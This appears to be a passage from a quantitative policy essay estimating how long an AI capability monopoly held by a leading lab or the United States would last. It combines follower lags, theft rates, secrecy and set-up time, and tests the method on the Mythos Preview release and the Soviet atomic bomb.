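A constant rate implies that a follower could catch up tomorrow, which is not quite right if it still has to train a model. The alternative is to treat each follower's lag as a fixed delay, so that a monopoly lasts only as long as the shortest lag. A rival lab two months behind would then end the leading lab's monopoly after two months, and an open-weight follower six months behind would end the country's monopoly after six.

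Those answers are close to 1.5 and 5.5 months, but the two methods can give very different results. If ten open-weight labs are all six months behind, the fixed-delay method still gives six months, while adding ten rates of two a year gives 18 days. The true figure is probably much closer to six months if the labs use similar chips and learn from the same American models.

Theft could happen at any time, so it makes sense to combine a fixed delay of *D* years for followers with a constant rate *λ* for theft. The average length is then

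(1 − *e*^(−*λD*)) / *λ* years.

With a delay of six months and a theft rate of 0.2, the country's monopoly lasts 5.7 months.

### Adding secrecy and subtracting set-up

The hidden lead to add is how long the holder keeps a capability secret minus how long the follower does. A leading lab now probably keeps a capability secret for one to three months. Between two leading labs, the difference is close to zero.

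Simple subtraction of the set-up time works for fixed delays. With constant rates it gives too low an answer, because some monopolies last much longer than average. If the rates add up to *Λ*, the net hidden lead is *H* and set-up takes *A*, with *A* longer than *H*, the average usable monopoly is

*e*^(−*Λ*(*A* − *H*)) / *Λ*.

Suppose the United States has a net hidden lead of two months and its officials need six months to learn the tool. Subtraction gives 2 + 5.5 − 6 = 1.5 months, while the formula gives 2.6 months. In just over half of cases, a rival has the tool before the officials are ready. A single lab with no net hidden lead and the same set-up time would have a usable monopoly for less than a day on average.

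### Ranges for the three tools

The estimates below assume that the United States holds the monopoly, and they measure the time between its first working version of a capability and a foreign rival's. They use fixed delays because most of the evidence consists of lags.

| Part of the estimate | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag, forecasting | 5 to 8 | Forecasting leaderboards |
| Follower's lag, bargaining | 6 to 10 | Judgement from private benchmarks and long tasks |
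| Follower's lag, verification | 5 to 8 | Judgement that it resembles forecasting |
| Net hidden lead | 0 to 3 | Judgement from a few known cases |
| Extra delay if the US withholds the model | 0 to 5 | Judgement about distillation |
| Set-up time | 6 | Assumption |

The five months for withholding come from the chip formula, assuming distillation saves a follower two-thirds of its compute. Withholding could add no delay if the follower can learn as much from other models on sale. Gan's estimate falls within this range. In his model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads adds 2.9 months to the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped advancing.

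Automated research could shorten or lengthen the monopoly. The low figures below assume that the follower's progress doubles in speed as soon as the leader has the tool, which halves the time the follower needs to catch up. The high figures assume that the leader works at double speed for a year before gaining the tool while the follower stays at its old speed, which adds 12 months. Nobody has yet observed either speedup.

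| Tool | Released | Withheld | Withheld, with automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 5 to 11 months | 5 to 16 months | 2.5 to 28 months |
| Bargaining | 6 to 13 months | 6 to 18 months | 3 to 30 months |
| Verification, for private monitoring | 5 to 11 months | 5 to 16 months | 2.5 to 28 months |

The high figures are unlikely because every factor would have to favor the leader at once. Taking the midpoint of each part gives eight months for a released forecasting tool and ten or eleven for a withheld one. The last column has no sensible midpoint because the answer depends mostly on whether the follower can speed up too.

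The verification row assumes that the rival has equally good data. If the rival's data is worse, the American advantage could last for years, but the data would be the cause. The row also excludes tools that both sides have to accept, because rivals have to share them.

If officials need six months to set up a tool, the usable monopoly lasts zero to five months for a released forecasting tool and zero to twelve months for a withheld bargaining tool. If they need 18 months, only automated research leaves any usable time, and at most a year.

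Judging by Mythos Preview, the range in the first column falls to between two weeks and three and a half months for a single lab.

### Errors that change the answer

Distillation is easy to count twice. Chinese labs were probably already distilling American models when researchers measured their lags, so the rate of two a year already includes any gains from distillation. Adding a separate rate of one a year for it would cut the estimate of the country's monopoly from 5.5 months to under four.

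Another common mistake is using evidence about one holder's lead to estimate another's. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, but that is not evidence of how long Anthropic can stay ahead of OpenAI. Similarly, OpenAI's quick response to Mythos Preview is not evidence that China was close.

Forecasters also go wrong when they add the rates of linked causes as if they were independent. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all depend on scarce chips, so one export rule could slow all three. Assuming that each catches up independently at a rate of twice a year would make the average wait for the first to catch up two months, but the best of them has usually taken four to eight.

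Using a single middle rate leaves out some of the uncertainty. If the follower's rate is two a year, the average wait is six months and the chance of waiting more than a year is 14%. If the rate is equally likely to be one or three a year, the average wait rises to eight months and the chance of waiting more than a year rises to 21%.

### Testing the method on Mythos Preview

For Anthropic alone, the method gives an average of 45 days and an 80% range of 5 to 102 days. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The monopoly lasted between 65 and about 107 days if judged by the stronger version that defenders were using. For US labs together, the method gives 166 days, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after 129 days.

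These are good results, but the test was easy because the ranges are wide and the rates draw partly on evidence from after April. The 42-day average wait also passes a fairer test, which allows only evidence a forecaster could have used at the time. The five waits behind that average had all ended by 5 March, a month before the announcement.

The estimate still depends on the choice of test. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also pointed to an analysis that found a smaller, cheaper model just as good when users gave it more guidance. If the capability is finding flaws, 45 days is probably too long an estimate for the monopoly.

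Projecting trends did a little worse. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's general ability 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch, with a 90% interval of about seven to 10.6 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale after six and a half months and scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost level with Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because those scores come from a different index than the one scaling01 used.

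### Testing it on the atomic bomb

A forecaster in July 1945 could have assumed that the Soviet Union would need as long to build an atomic bomb as the United States had, just under three years. It took 49 months, so that estimate would have been about a year too short, but still much closer than the official American forecast of mid-1953.

For the US nuclear monopoly, the constant-rate method gives a fairly accurate median, but its range is too wide to be useful. The other twelve cases in the historical pool lasted 78 months on average, which implies a median of 54 months, close to the actual 49. But the 80% range runs from eight months to 15 years, and no country could have built uranium mines and reactors from almost nothing in eight months. Most of the twelve cases also came later, so nobody could have made this forecast in 1945.

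The bomb also shows that forecasters can underestimate how long a monopoly will last if they treat linked causes as separate. Without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have needed five or six years to build a bomb, a rate of about 0.18 a year. Adding a separate rate of 0.2 a year for theft gives an average of 31 months, which is far too short. A stolen design only speeds up the follower's own work, so it should not have a separate rate, unlike stolen model weights.

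Set-up took roughly three of the four years, if the monopoly became useful at about fifty bombs.

### What should change the estimate

New evidence should change the rates gradually. A simple way to do this is to treat the starting rate of two a year as if it came from four endings in two years of monopoly. If a new American capability stays exclusive for a year, the rate falls to 4 / 3, or 1.3 a year, and the expected length of the next monopoly rises from 5.5 to 7.8 months. The weight given to the starting rate is a judgement.

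| Observation | Effect on a US monopoly |
|---|---|
| Chinese models twice match a new leader within three months on private tests and long tasks | Follower's rate rises to about 4, average falls to 2.9 months |
| No Chinese lab matches a new capability for a year | Average rises to 7.8 months |
| Investigators confirm that a state has stolen a leading model's weights | That monopoly ends; at one theft a year, the average for others falls to 4 months |
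| American labs' progress speeds up and Chinese labs' does not | Use the upper half of the automated-research range |
| Officials train on an older tool before the new one works | Set-up time falls, and the usable monopoly grows |

The sizes given for the first two effects are illustrative, and a forecaster should wait until more than one benchmark shows the same result before adjusting the estimate. The second observation is especially worth watching for in 2027 because of the new American rule on remote access to chips.

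China could also shorten the lag by putting more of its chips into one project. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States and China both divide their chips among many companies. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. A merger of Chinese labs, or a government order to pool their chips, would therefore affect the lag more than a small change in China's total computing power.

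If the leader stops improving its models, perhaps under an agreement, the estimate should use the longer catch-up time, 12 months in Gan's example. If both countries pause, a follower that secretly restarts after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years would need 5.7, because it has more chips by then. The gap in ability stays the same during the pause, so a forecaster who tracked only that gap would miss the fall in catch-up time.
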